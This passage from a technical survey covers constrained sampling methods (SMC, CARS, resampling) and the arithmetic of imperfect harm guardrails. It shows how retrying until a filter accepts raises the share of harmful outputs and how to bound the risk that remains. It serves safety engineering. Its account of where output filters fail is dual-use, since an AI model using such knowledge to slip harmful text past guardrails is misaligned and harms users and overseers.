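| Text patterns | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.990 |

The correction helped most on planning goals, where it nearly tripled the score of plain masking. It added nothing for molecules and patterns. In those two tasks, the prefix check never accepts a prefix that has no valid ending, so masking runs into fewer dead ends. On database queries, discarding invalid drafts did about as well as the new method and took 2.8 seconds per query instead of 5.3.

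The reduction in checks is clearest on text patterns, the only task where testing the whole vocabulary was feasible. Full masking took 6.9 seconds per text, while the adaptive version without SMC took 0.13 seconds and tested only two or three tokens in most steps.

### Proposals that look ahead

A better proposal makes the weights more equal, so SMC needs fewer particles. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds two such proposals for constraints that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one token at a time.

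Ordinary masking allows any token that could lead to a valid text of some length, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the token limit. Dang and colleagues work backwards from that limit to mark the states from which the automaton can still finish in the number of steps left. They forbid every token that leads to any other state, so every output is valid within the limit.

This mask still treats a token with one unlikely valid ending the same as a token with many likely ones. Their second proposal therefore adds an estimate of V. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model with a fixed number of internal states, to imitate the language model. When a finite automaton defines which endings are valid, a program can add up the probabilities of all valid endings under the hidden Markov model. This is the tractable case that Pachet and Roy identified. The sum is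 the exact V for the hidden Markov model but not for the language model, so importance weights correct for the difference.

On 1,000 function-calling problems in JSON format, ordinary masking with 16 particles produced valid output 95.4 percent of the time, and both new proposals did so every time. Accuracy with 16 particles was 69.7 percent for ordinary masking and 71.6 percent for the second proposal. On 500 database questions, the results were:

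| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking within the token limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With the hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the differences between proposals are small compared with the gain from using more particles. The hidden Markov model slows generation by a factor of 3 to 10, depending on its size, while the limit-aware mask adds almost no overhead.

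More accurate sampling does not always give better answers. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that on a task called Gloss, a ten-particle SMC sampler scored 0.236, while taking the most likely allowed token at each step scored 0.339. A model trained with reinforcement learning reached about 0.55 in one pass. The SMC sampler weighted its particles by a measure of faithfulness to the source text, so its target was not plain p_G. But even exact samples from p_G reproduce the model's mistakes wherever the constraint allows them.

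### Remembering what failed

The methods so far discard any information about invalid prefixes once they return a reply. A system that needs many replies to the same prompt can instead record invalid prefixes and improve with each draw. This idea comes from 2024 work by Park and colleagues on grammar-aligned decoding, their name for sampling from the model conditioned on a grammar. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* explains, their algorithm, ASAp, starts by treating V as 1 for every prefix not yet known to be invalid, which is an overestimate. Each new text reveals more invalid prefixes, and the algorithm subtracts their probability.

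Early corrections can go in the wrong direction. In the two-sentence example, ASAp's first reply opens with A half the time, as under masking. If it opens with B, the algorithm corrects only for the tenth of the endings after B that are forbidden. The probability that the next reply opens with A then rises to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, which is further from the target.

Accounts of ASAp differ on whether it is exact because they describe different versions, and both are correct about the version they describe. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* describes a version that discards an invalid draft, records it and starts again. Discarding the failed drafts makes the sampling exact. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* describes a version that generates every sample under a mask and returns all of them, so it is exact only in the limit and can take thousands of samples to converge.

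The memory can also make sampling slow. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full grammar for SQL, the standard database query language. Their own trained predictor of V took three to four seconds, but it only approximates V.

The variant in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, called CARS, keeps the record and also discards failed drafts. To see why this is exact, suppose the ruled-out texts have total probability r. The next draft is then any other text y with probability p(y)/(1 − r). Accepted texts are never ruled out, so their probabilities keep their original ratios, and the first draft to pass follows p_G. The next draft passes with probability Z/(1 − r), which rises as r grows.

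CARS learns more from each draft than older adaptive methods, which rule out only the text that failed. For example, suppose a grammar accepts sums of zeros and ones, such as 1+0+1, and a draft begins "0++". An older method removes only that beginning, which has a probability of 0.09 in the paper's example. CARS also uses the grammar to find the other tokens that would have been invalid at each earlier position and removes those too, bringing the total probability removed to about 0.64. CARS removes invalid alternatives even when the draft is valid.

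The experiments compared CARS with other exact methods, with masking, with the adaptive SMC method above, and with a Markov chain method that refines each sample over ten steps. The tasks in the table are to write molecules of a given chemical class and to answer questions with SQL queries.

| Method | Status | Drafts for 100 molecules | Chemically valid molecules | SQL accuracy | Drafts per SQL query |
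|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | exact | 793 | 85% | 0.576 | 2.06 |
| Older adaptive rejection | exact | 220 | 87% | 0.574 | 1.39 |
| CARS | exact | 183 | 87% | 0.578 | 1.11 |
| Masking | biased | 100 | 70% | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive SMC, ten particles | exact in the limit | 1,000 | 80% | 0.567 | 10 |
| Markov chain, ten steps | exact in the limit | 1,000 | 79% | 0.569 | 10 |

The exact methods have nearly the same accuracy because they sample from the same distribution, but they use different numbers of drafts. Masking is clearly worse on quality, while the gap in SQL accuracy between the exact methods and the two approximate ones is within the noise. Absolute scores aren't comparable across papers. Plain masking with the same model on the same SQL benchmark scored 0.525 here, 0.569 in the adaptive SMC paper and 0.598 in Dang and colleagues' tests.

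CARS helped more in a test that generated XML files for finding bugs in software. It produced 100 valid files in 440 drafts, whereas rejection sampling and the older adaptive method failed to produce 100 in 2,000. With one SQL test grammar, however, no exact method reached 100 within the limit for two of the models. CARS also does badly if a rule requires something like a particular token at position 20, because each failed draft then rules out only one of a vast number of paths.

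### Changing a draft to fit the constraint

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, start from a complete draft instead of building a reply token by token. Theirs is one of the few methods of this kind with a test on toxic language. It has four steps:

1. Draw a draft d from the model with no constraint.
2. For each position, work out how likely every possible token would be if all the other tokens of d stayed as they are. This gives a simple distribution over texts close to d, in which each position is independent of the others.
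3. Condition that simple distribution on the constraint exactly, and draw a new text y from it.
4. Repeat to get several texts, weight them, and return one in proportion to its weight.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the second word of a three-word sentence is "hate" with probability 0.4, "love" with 0.5 and "adore" with 0.1, and the constraint forbids "hate". Conditioning on the constraint raises "love" to 0.83 and "adore" to 0.17. Banned expressions of several words constrain several positions jointly, so Ahmed and colleagues compile the constraint into a logical circuit, a network of AND and OR operations that lets a program add up the probabilities of all valid combinations. This works because the positions are independent, so it would not work on the language model's own distribution.

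Write S_d(y) for the simple distribution around d, and S_d(y|C) for the same distribution conditioned on the constraint. The weight is

w = [p(y) × S_y(d)] / [p(d) × S_d(y|C)]

The denominator is the probability of drawing d and then changing it to y. The numerator describes the reverse, starting from y and moving to d. Since S_y(d) sums to one over all drafts d, the numerators for each y sum to p(y), so the weighted samples have the right proportions. Every returned text meets the constraint, but the distribution is exact only in the limit of many samples.

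If we treat each sentence of the two-sentence example as one token, this proposal happens to give A and B equal chances before weighting, just as masking does. But its weights range from 0.011 to 8.1, while masking has only the weights 0.1 and 0.9, so in this example it would need more samples than masking for the same accuracy. Step 2 also takes a lot of computation if carried out literally, because with a vocabulary of 128,000, about 2.6 million texts differ from a 20-token draft in one position.

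In their toxicity test, Ahmed and colleagues banned a public list of profanities and slurs from the output of Llama 3 8B. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of almost 100,000 sentence openings. They sampled several continuations of each prompt and used Perspective API, a separate classifier, to score the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. For each prompt, they recorded the highest score and whether any continuation was toxic.

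| Method | Worst score, toxic prompts | Worst score, other prompts | Any toxic, toxic prompts | Any toxic, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.43 | 0.20 | 38.3% | 7.6% |
| Masking the banned words | 0.40 | 0.19 | 32.4% | 6.9% |
| Locally constrained resampling | 0.37 | 0.19 | 28.0% | 6.4% |

On toxic prompts, the method reduced toxicity by almost twice as much as masking, and the text was equally fluent by the measure used. This is probably because masking lets the model begin a hostile sentence and only replaces the banned word at the end, whereas p_G makes beginnings that tend to lead to banned words less likely. A separate classifier scored the toxicity, so the result is better evidence of reduced harm than a score from the filter itself would be.

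The test provides limited evidence about guardrails because its constraint was a word list. More than a quarter of toxic prompts still led to a toxic continuation, since a text can be hateful without using any listed word. The comparison also omitted plain rejection sampling, which redrafts a reply until it contains no listed word. This would have sampled exactly from the same target, and because most drafts probably contain no listed word, it would have needed little more than one draft per reply.

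The paper's method solved every Sudoku puzzle, while GPT-4o mini solved 41 percent and Gemini 1.5 Flash 31 percent. The perfect score is no evidence about sampling, because a normal Sudoku has only one solution and any method that satisfies the constraint must return it.

### What a learned guardrail lacks

Most of these methods rely on knowing when a prefix has no acceptable continuation, which can be determined with a grammar but not with a learned guardrail. Accepting such a prefix only wastes computation. But if a prefix check rejects a prefix that does have an acceptable continuation, the system never samples any reply with that beginning, and reweighting the samples cannot restore those replies. This happens, for example, when a guardrail flags the opening of the reply about fraudulent emails.

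Even a perfect harm guardrail could rarely rule out a prefix, because nearly every prefix has some acceptable ending. CARS stays exact without prefix checks, so an operator could use it with a guardrail that judges only complete replies. On ordinary prose, however, it would be barely faster than plain redrafting.

Checking every candidate token with a guardrail can also take too long. A parser can often check the whole vocabulary in one query. Yu and colleagues' guardrail took 36 milliseconds per call, so running it separately on 128,000 candidate tokens would take about 77 minutes for each token of the reply. Testing two or three tokens, as the adaptive method usually does, would take about a tenth of a second.

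| Method | Relation to p_G | What it needs to know about unfinished text |
|---|---|---|
| CARS | exact | nothing, but it is fast only with certain rejections |
| ASAp | exact in the limit | which prefixes are certain to fail |
| Adaptive weighted rejection with SMC | exact in the limit | which tokens are certain to fail |
| Tractable proposals with SMC | exact in the limit | the constraint as a finite automaton |
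| Locally constrained resampling | exact in the limit | the constraint as a logical circuit |
| SMC with learned twists | exact in the limit | an estimate of V, which may be wrong |

SMC with learned twists suits a harm guardrail best, as long as the twists are never zero for a prefix that could still lead to an accepted reply. The guardrail then judges only complete replies, and errors in the twists waste particles but don't affect correctness. If every particle fails the final check, the system must start again or refuse.

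Weights can also correct the segment redrafting in C-SafeGen, but they require a(h), the rate at which the next claim passes. The adaptive SMC paper gives a simple way to estimate it. After a claim passes, the system keeps drafting from the same boundary until another one does, then divides 1 by one more than the total number of failures. With four failures before the first pass and five more before the second, the estimate is 1/10. The system keeps the claim that passed first and multiplies the estimates along each reply to get the reply's weight. Resampling among several such replies then approaches p_G if Kang and colleagues' assumption about rejected prefixes holds. The extra drafts double the computation for each reply, and the system has to hide all the replies until it chooses one.

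These corrections are worthwhile only for prompts with a low acceptance rate. Ten particles take roughly as much compute as ten complete drafts, while plain rejection sampling is exact and needs 1/Z drafts on average. When more than one draft in ten passes, rejection sampling uses less compute on average than a ten-particle sampler and is more accurate.

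## What a guardrail's mistakes do to the accepted outputs

Every method so far tries to sample from p_G, the model's distribution conditioned on the guardrail accepting the output, whether or not the output is safe. If the guardrail accepts a harmful text by mistake, p_G raises that text's probability by a factor of 1/Z, just as it does for accepted harmless texts. More accurate sampling cannot fix this, because even an exact sampler for p_G reproduces the guardrail's mistakes.

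### The harmful share of accepted outputs

For a given prompt, let h be the share of the model's drafts that are harmful. The false acceptance rate f is the share of those harmful drafts that the guardrail passes. The share of harmless drafts that it passes is t, so the false rejection rate is 1 − t. A random draft is harmful and passes with probability hf, and is harmless and passes with probability (1 − h)t. Adding these gives

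Z = hf + (1 − h)t

and the harmful share of the accepted outputs is hf/Z.

Take a prompt for which 90 percent of drafts are harmful (h = 0.9), and a guardrail that accepts 5 percent of harmful drafts (f = 0.05) and 95 percent of harmless ones (t = 0.95). Then hf = 0.045 and (1 − h)t = 0.095, so the guardrail accepts 14 percent of all drafts (Z = 0.14), and about 32 percent of the accepted outputs are harmful. The harmful share is this high, even though the guardrail judges 95 percent of both kinds of draft correctly, because harmful drafts outnumber harmless ones nine to one.

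Written as odds, harmful to harmless, the result is

[h/(1 − h)] × (f/t)

The guardrail multiplies the model's odds by f/t, which is 1/19 here, so odds of 9 to 1 before filtering become 9 to 19 after it. The guardrail's effect on the odds therefore depends only on the ratio of f to t.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for Z to study checkers that judge whether an answer is correct. It rates a checker by Youden's index, t − f. The guardrail above has an index of 0.9, and one with t = 0.5 and f = 0.005 has an index of 0.495. But the second guardrail has a smaller f/t, so a smaller share of its accepted outputs is harmful, about 8 percent on the same prompt. It needs 18 drafts per accepted output instead of 7.

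Both f and t are averages over the texts that a particular model writes for a particular prompt, so the same guardrail can have different values of each for different models and prompts. For example, its f can be low on most prompts and high on a few.

### Refusing once or retrying

A system that refuses as soon as the guardrail rejects a draft returns a harmful output with probability hf, which rises to hf/Z if the system instead keeps drafting until one passes. The table uses f = 0.05 and t = 0.95 throughout. For the system that refuses after one rejection, any requests not covered by the two outcomes in the table end in a refusal.

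| Harmful share of drafts, h | Z | Refuse after one rejection: harmful | Refuse after one rejection: harmless | Retry until acceptance: harmful | Retry until acceptance: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.941 | 0.050% | 94.05% | 0.053% | 99.95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.059 | 4.95% | 0.95% | 84% | 16% |

At h = 0.01, the two designs deliver almost the same amount of harm, and retrying replaces nearly all refusals with harmless answers. At h = 0.9, retrying delivers about seven times as much harm as refusing, because 1/Z is about 7.

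If the system refuses after one rejection, the probability of harm on a prompt is at most f, since h is at most 1. Retrying removes this limit, because as h approaches 1, almost every output that eventually passes is a false acceptance, however small f is.

Z can also be small because the guardrail rejects too many harmless drafts. With h = 0.01, f = 0.05 and t = 0.1, Z is about 0.1, so retrying raises the chance of a harmful output about tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 percent. The multiplier is larger than at h = 0.9, but the resulting risk is much smaller because few drafts are harmful.

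Retrying multiplies harmless answers by 1/Z too, so at h = 0.9 the system delivers about 2.1 harmless answers for each harmful one with or without retrying. Whether the extra harmless answers justify the extra harm depends on how useful they are. If nine drafts in ten are harmful, the request is probably harmful, and many of the harmless drafts may decline it. In that case, retrying mostly replaces the system's refusal with the model's own, and it delivers harmful answers to another 28 percent of requests.

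### Research on imperfect checkers

The closest research concerns wrong answers, not harmful ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model can match a strong one by writing programs until one passes a set of tests. They used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The tests that came with each task were the checker, and a much larger set determined whether a program was really correct.

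Some wrong programs passed the original tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they didn't catch the error.

For a given task, retrying can raise the chance that some program passes, but it cannot change the share of passing programs that are correct. That share is (1 − h)t/Z, where h is now the share of drafts that are wrong, and it limits the accuracy that retrying can reach. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and that several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

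They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even though computation carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the task at all.

Programs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong because tasks differ in difficulty, even though attempts at the same task are independent. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, on which a larger share of drafts is wrong. In a simplified calculation with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and each attempt succeeds on 87 percent of easy tasks and 13 percent of hard ones. The checker passes every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 16 percent of the programs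 accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42 percent on the second and 58 percent on the third.

The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that a system with N drafts returns a correct answer:

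[(1 − h)t/Z] × [1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ]

The first factor is the share of accepted drafts that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one draft passes, as in the earlier formula for capped attempts. The system here picks at random among the drafts that pass. Iyengar proves the formula by giving each draft a random arrival time, so that picking at random is the same as taking the earliest accepted draft. Replacing (1 − h)t with hf gives the chance of a wrong answer, or of a harmful one if h is the share of harmful drafts. The formula assumes that the drafts for each task are independent.

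Iyengar tested the formula on public data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, using checkers that included unit tests and language-model judges. A planner based on the formula used a small labelled sample to choose options such as the number of drafts, the models to draw them from and the strictness of the checker. On tasks it had not been fitted to, a version of this planner came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

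The two papers appear to disagree about stronger models because they measure different things. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is hf/Z. Iyengar found that 1.5 percent of the wrong HumanEval programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the tests, compared with 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, and presents this as a replication of the earlier result. A strong model can have a higher f but a lower hf/Z because it writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if Vicuna-7B is wrong 90 percent of the time and GPT-4o 10 percent, and all correct programs pass, then 12 percent of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs are wrong and 3 percent of GPT-4o's.

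If harm guardrails behave in the same way, an operator who upgrades the model should measure f again, since the new model's harmful drafts may be harder to recognise. For checkers that give a score, adjusting the threshold might be enough. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 such checkers accepted more of the wrong answers from the stronger of two models. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each model so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed.

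The algebra applies to harm as well as to errors, but the practical advice doesn't carry over directly, because Iyengar counts giving no answer as a failure, just like giving a wrong one. For a harm guardrail, a refusal is usually a much smaller failure than a harmful reply, which is a reason to allow fewer attempts.

### False rejections and lost answers

Lowering f usually lowers t too. Kumar and colleagues call f the residual risk, and count false rejections and added delay as parts of a guardrail's "usability loss". Their "no free lunch" hypothesis is that any reduction in residual risk must make the output less useful or the system less usable.

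One of their comparisons shows this trade-off. They used the language model Mistral Large as a guardrail, once with a short instruction and once with a detailed one that defined each kind of harm. With the detailed instruction, the guardrail's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines the two kinds of error) rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on a set of disguised harmful requests, but fell from 0.95 to 0.88 on a set of requests that only look harmful. If every request in the second set is harmless, the guardrail's false rejection rate on that set rose from about 9 to 21 percent.

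Asking the same model to reason step by step lowered both scores, to 0.84 and 0.83. One guardrail can therefore be worse than another on both scores, and replacing it with the better one does not reduce accuracy. The hypothesis is more convincing when applied to making one guardrail stricter than to every choice between guardrails. The evidence is also weaker for replies than for requests, because the language-model guardrails were instructed to judge user queries.

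The effect of a false rejection depends on what the system does next. If it produces one draft and doesn't retry, the user loses the answer. In an example from Iyengar, a coding system solved 32.5 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. When a checker accepted only fixes that scored at least 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and the system made no second attempt.

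Retrying recovers the lost answer if the guardrail's mistakes are spread evenly across different kinds of answers, but it changes what the user receives if they fall mostly on one kind. Suppose 80 percent of the harmless drafts for a medical question state a dose and 20 percent are vague. If the guardrail accepts a tenth of the drafts that state a dose and all of the vague ones, it accepts 28 percent of the harmless drafts overall (t = 0.28), and only 29 percent of the harmless answers that users receive state a dose. An operator who counted refusals would find none and might conclude that the guardrail had not affected harmless answers.

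### How often current guardrails make mistakes

Published error rates for guardrails vary widely because studies use different texts, labels and thresholds. These studies also use "false positive" to mean a harmless text that the guardrail rejects, whereas research on checkers uses it to mean a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

*PGuard* (2026) reports the figures closest to everyday use, from tests on harmless real-world traffic. Different versions of the PGuard guardrail blocked an average of 2.3 to 2.8 percent of text responses and 3.7 to 5.1 percent of queries. The rates for responses were broadly similar to those of the other guardrails tested, and about 50 times the 0.05 percent that Anthropic's more narrowly focused classifiers flagged in its shadow deployment.

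*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8 percent. Two other guardrails rejected one and three, respectively, but let more attacks through. A low false rejection rate is therefore evidence of a good guardrail only if the false acceptance rate is also low. These figures are for prompts, so they don't give t, which concerns outputs.

*ExpGuard* (2026) measures what share of harmful responses guardrails reject when they are set to reject 1 percent of harmless ones. On responses about finance, medicine and law, Llama Guard 3 rejected 48.1 percent of the harmful ones. The share was 67 percent in finance, 40 percent in medicine and 37 percent in law. The original Llama Guard rejected 35 percent overall, and Llama Guard 2 rejected 14 percent.

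Llama Guard 3 had f = 0.519 and t = 0.99 on this test. At these rates, it would accept about 57 percent of the outputs for a prompt with h = 0.9 (Z ≈ 0.57), and 83 percent of those accepted would be harmful. For a prompt with h = 0.01, it would reduce the harmful share from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. The specialised subjects probably make this test harder than most, but the calculation shows how little protection a guardrail can give at a threshold that suits users because it rejects few harmless outputs.

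Many studies report only an F1 score, which isn't enough to calculate f and t. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on final responses, 45 percent of them unsafe, and found F1 scores from 35 to 86 percent. A guardrail could score 86 percent by catching every harmful response and rejecting 26 percent of the harmless ones, or by accepting every harmless response and missing 24 percent of the harmful ones. At h = 0.9, none of the outputs accepted by the first guardrail would be harmful, compared with 69 percent of those accepted by the second.

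The labels add more uncertainty, because Wu and colleagues decided which responses were unsafe mainly by a majority vote of three language models. If those models miss the same unsafe responses as the guardrail, the measured f is too low. Most of the guardrails also did worse on the model's written reasoning than on its final answer, so f may be higher in a system that shows the reasoning to users.

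### Stricter thresholds and fewer attempts

An operator could accept this arithmetic and still argue that the harm is avoidable, because operators set both the threshold and the number of attempts. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers f from 0.05 to 0.01 and t from 0.95 to 0.80.

| Setting | h = 0.9: harmful, one draft | h = 0.9: harmful, retrying | h = 0.9: drafts when retrying | h = 0.01: refused, one draft | h = 0.01: drafts when retrying |
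|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.05, t = 0.95 | 4.5% | 32% | 7.1 | 5.9% | 1.06 |
| f = 0.01, t = 0.80 | 0.9% | 10% | 11.2 | 20.8% | 1.26 |

The stricter threshold cuts the rate of harmful outputs with retries by two-thirds, to 10 percent, which is still more than twice the rate for the looser threshold with a single draft. With a single draft, the stricter threshold makes the system refuse one in five ordinary requests instead of one in 17. With retries, its main drawback is extra computation and waiting.

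A stricter threshold lowers the harmful share of accepted outputs only if it reduces f, the fraction of harmful texts accepted, by a larger factor than t, the fraction of harmless texts accepted. It cannot remove harmful texts that the guardrail scores as clearly safe. Once those are the only harmful texts left, raising the threshold further mostly removes harmless texts.

The same condition applies to taking the majority verdict of several judges. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with the majority of nine calls. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 percent more correct ones. On mathematics problems, it accepted 5 percent more wrong answers and 3 percent more correct ones, so the extra calls did not help. More votes cannot correct a mistake that most judges share, and a third of the wrong mathematics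 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Limiting the number of drafts helps because prompts differ in h, as in the programming experiments. Suppose 95 percent of prompts are ordinary, with h = 0.01, and 5 percent are dangerous, with h = 0.9, while f = 0.05 and t = 0.95 for both. Most ordinary prompts get an answer on the first draft, so nearly all the prompts that need a third or fourth draft are dangerous.

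| Maximum drafts | Harmful | Harmless | Refused | Harmful share of replies accepted on the last draft allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 89.8% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.47% | 95.5% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 96.2% | 3.2% | 20% |
| No limit | 1.66% | 98.3% | 0% | approaches 32% |

Allowing a second draft gives a harmless answer to another 5.7 percent of requests and a harmful one to another 0.2 percent. Removing the limit altogether adds only 2.8 percent more harmless answers and makes harm 3.5 times as common. If one harmful reply is as bad as ten harmless answers are good, it is worth allowing a second draft but not a third. If it is as bad as 100 harmless answers are good, the system should refuse after the first rejection. Above about 330, even first drafts do more harm than good on average, and the operator needs a better guardrail or a safer model.

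The two remedies can work better together than separately. With the stricter threshold and up to two drafts, the system refuses 4.3 percent of ordinary requests, compared with 5.9 percent with the looser threshold and one draft. At h = 0.9, it delivers harmful output in 1.7 percent of requests instead of 4.5 percent. Iyengar's planner followed a similar pattern on the software problems, using no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

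This advantage disappears if the guardrail's false rejections cluster on certain prompts, because redrafting cannot help when the guardrail rejects every draft. An operator therefore has to measure f and t for each prompt, using several drafts, before choosing a threshold and a limit.

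## Bounding the remaining risk from test data

The risk that remains in p_G has to be measured with something other than the guardrail's own 0/1 verdict. Every output drawn from p_G has G = 1, so measuring by the verdict always gives a risk of zero. Test data add information if the sampler only approximates p_G and can return rejected texts, or if risk is measured with a graded score. They also add information if people or an independent classifier label the outputs for harm, which is the only way to detect harmful outputs that the guardrail accepts.

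For their claim-by-claim system, C-SafeGen, Kang and colleagues use the graded score, which is one minus the guardrail's probability of "safe". A reply that passes the threshold can therefore still have a risk of 0.3.

### From a calibration set to an upper bound

C-SafeGen's Theorem 1 turns a sample of scored outputs into an upper bound on risk. The formula appeared earlier in *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), which studies models that retrieve documents before answering. The operator collects n prompts, called the calibration set, runs the finished system on each, and averages the risk scores to get the observed mean risk R̂. The true mean could be higher because the sampled outputs may happen to be less risky than usual.

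To allow for luck, the method considers a candidate value b for the true average and asks how likely a sample mean as low as R̂ would then be. Two inequalities limit that probability:

Hoeffding: at most e^(−n·kl(R̂, b))

Bentkus: at most e × P(a binomial count with n trials and probability b is at most nR̂, rounded up)

Here e is about 2.718, and kl(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities a and b of heads. For each inequality, the method raises b until the limit falls to δ, the chance of error the operator accepts, such as 0.05. It then reports the smaller of the two values of b.

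Taking the smaller of the two bounds keeps the chance of error at most δ. Both bounds fail only when the observed mean is unusually low, and whenever the less error-prone bound fails, the other fails too. With two arbitrary 95 percent bounds, taking the smaller could raise the chance of error to 10 percent. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) derives the combined bound.

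Suppose none of 300 test outputs fails, with each output counted as 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so the bound b is 0.99 percent. Bentkus's inequality gives 1.32 percent. The reported bound is the smaller of the two, 0.99 percent. With three failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.11 percent and Bentkus's gives 3.04 percent, so the reported bound is 3.04 percent.

For 0/1 labels, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial calculation instead, which gives 2.56 percent in the example with three failures. For graded scores, they recommend a bound that takes the variance into account, because the combined bound does not account for how much the scores vary. The combined bound would be 3.04 percent whether all 300 outputs scored 0.01 or three failed completely and 297 were perfect.

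Independent labels also contain errors. If the labellers recognise only 80 percent of the harmful outputs that pass the guardrail, a bound of 1 percent on labelled harm becomes a bound of 1.25 percent on actual harm. They may recognise a smaller share of these outputs than of harmful text in general, because the guardrail has already removed the obvious cases.

### Average risk and the risk of one output

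As worded, Theorem 1 states that the risk of the single output for prompt x is at most the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof instead supports a claim about average risk, because the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities concern how far a sample average can fall below the true average.

Suppose one output in ten has a risk of 1 and the others have a risk of 0. If 100 of 1,000 calibration outputs have a risk of 1, the bound is about 0.12, which correctly bounds the true average of 0.10. But the risk of a new output exceeds 0.12 one time in ten, twice as often as the theorem's wording allows at δ = 0.05.

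*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which the C-SafeGen proof follows, defines risk as an average from the start. There, the 95 percent refers to the drawing of the calibration set. If many operators each drew their own set and computed a bound, at least 95 percent of the bounds would lie above the true average risk.

An average failure rate over prompts can hide failures concentrated on a few of them. A bound of 1 percent is compatible with a system that fails once in 100 attempts on every prompt, and also with one that always fails on one prompt in 100. Drawing many outputs for each prompt does not solve this. Ten outputs for each of 30 prompts provide evidence about only 30 prompts, but the formula would treat them as 300 independent tests.

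### Sample sizes for rare harms

The number of outputs needed grows in inverse proportion to the bound. The table uses the exact binomial calculation, with figures above 1,000 rounded.

| Upper bound wanted | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% | Two failures, 95% | No failures, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 46,000 |

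A bound of 0.01 percent therefore needs about 30,000 outputs without a single failure. If the operator finds one failure, the test needs another 17,400 outputs with no further failures. The operator has to plan this extension in advance, because extending a test only after a disappointing result makes the stated confidence too high.

Having people label 30,000 outputs is already expensive, and some deployments need far lower rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. A bound of one in a billion would require about three billion clean outputs.

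The paper's alternative is the extrapolation mentioned earlier, which takes the ten test queries most likely to produce the unwanted behaviour and fits a power law to how −log of the highest probability shrinks as the number of queries grows. For example, if −log is 10 for the worst of 100 queries and 8 for the worst of 1,000, it shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase, to about 5.1 for the worst of 100,000. The highest probability therefore rises from about 0.00005 among 100 queries to about 0.006 among 100,000.

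In tests that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, the forecasts of the worst query's probability were too low 34 percent of the time. An operator can use such a forecast to anticipate failures too rare to appear in a test set, but it has no guaranteed level of confidence.

### Certifying several settings at once

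Theorem 1 covers one setting fixed in advance, but operators usually compare several settings, such as different thresholds, and choose one after looking at the results. Suppose ten settings all have a true risk just above the target, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

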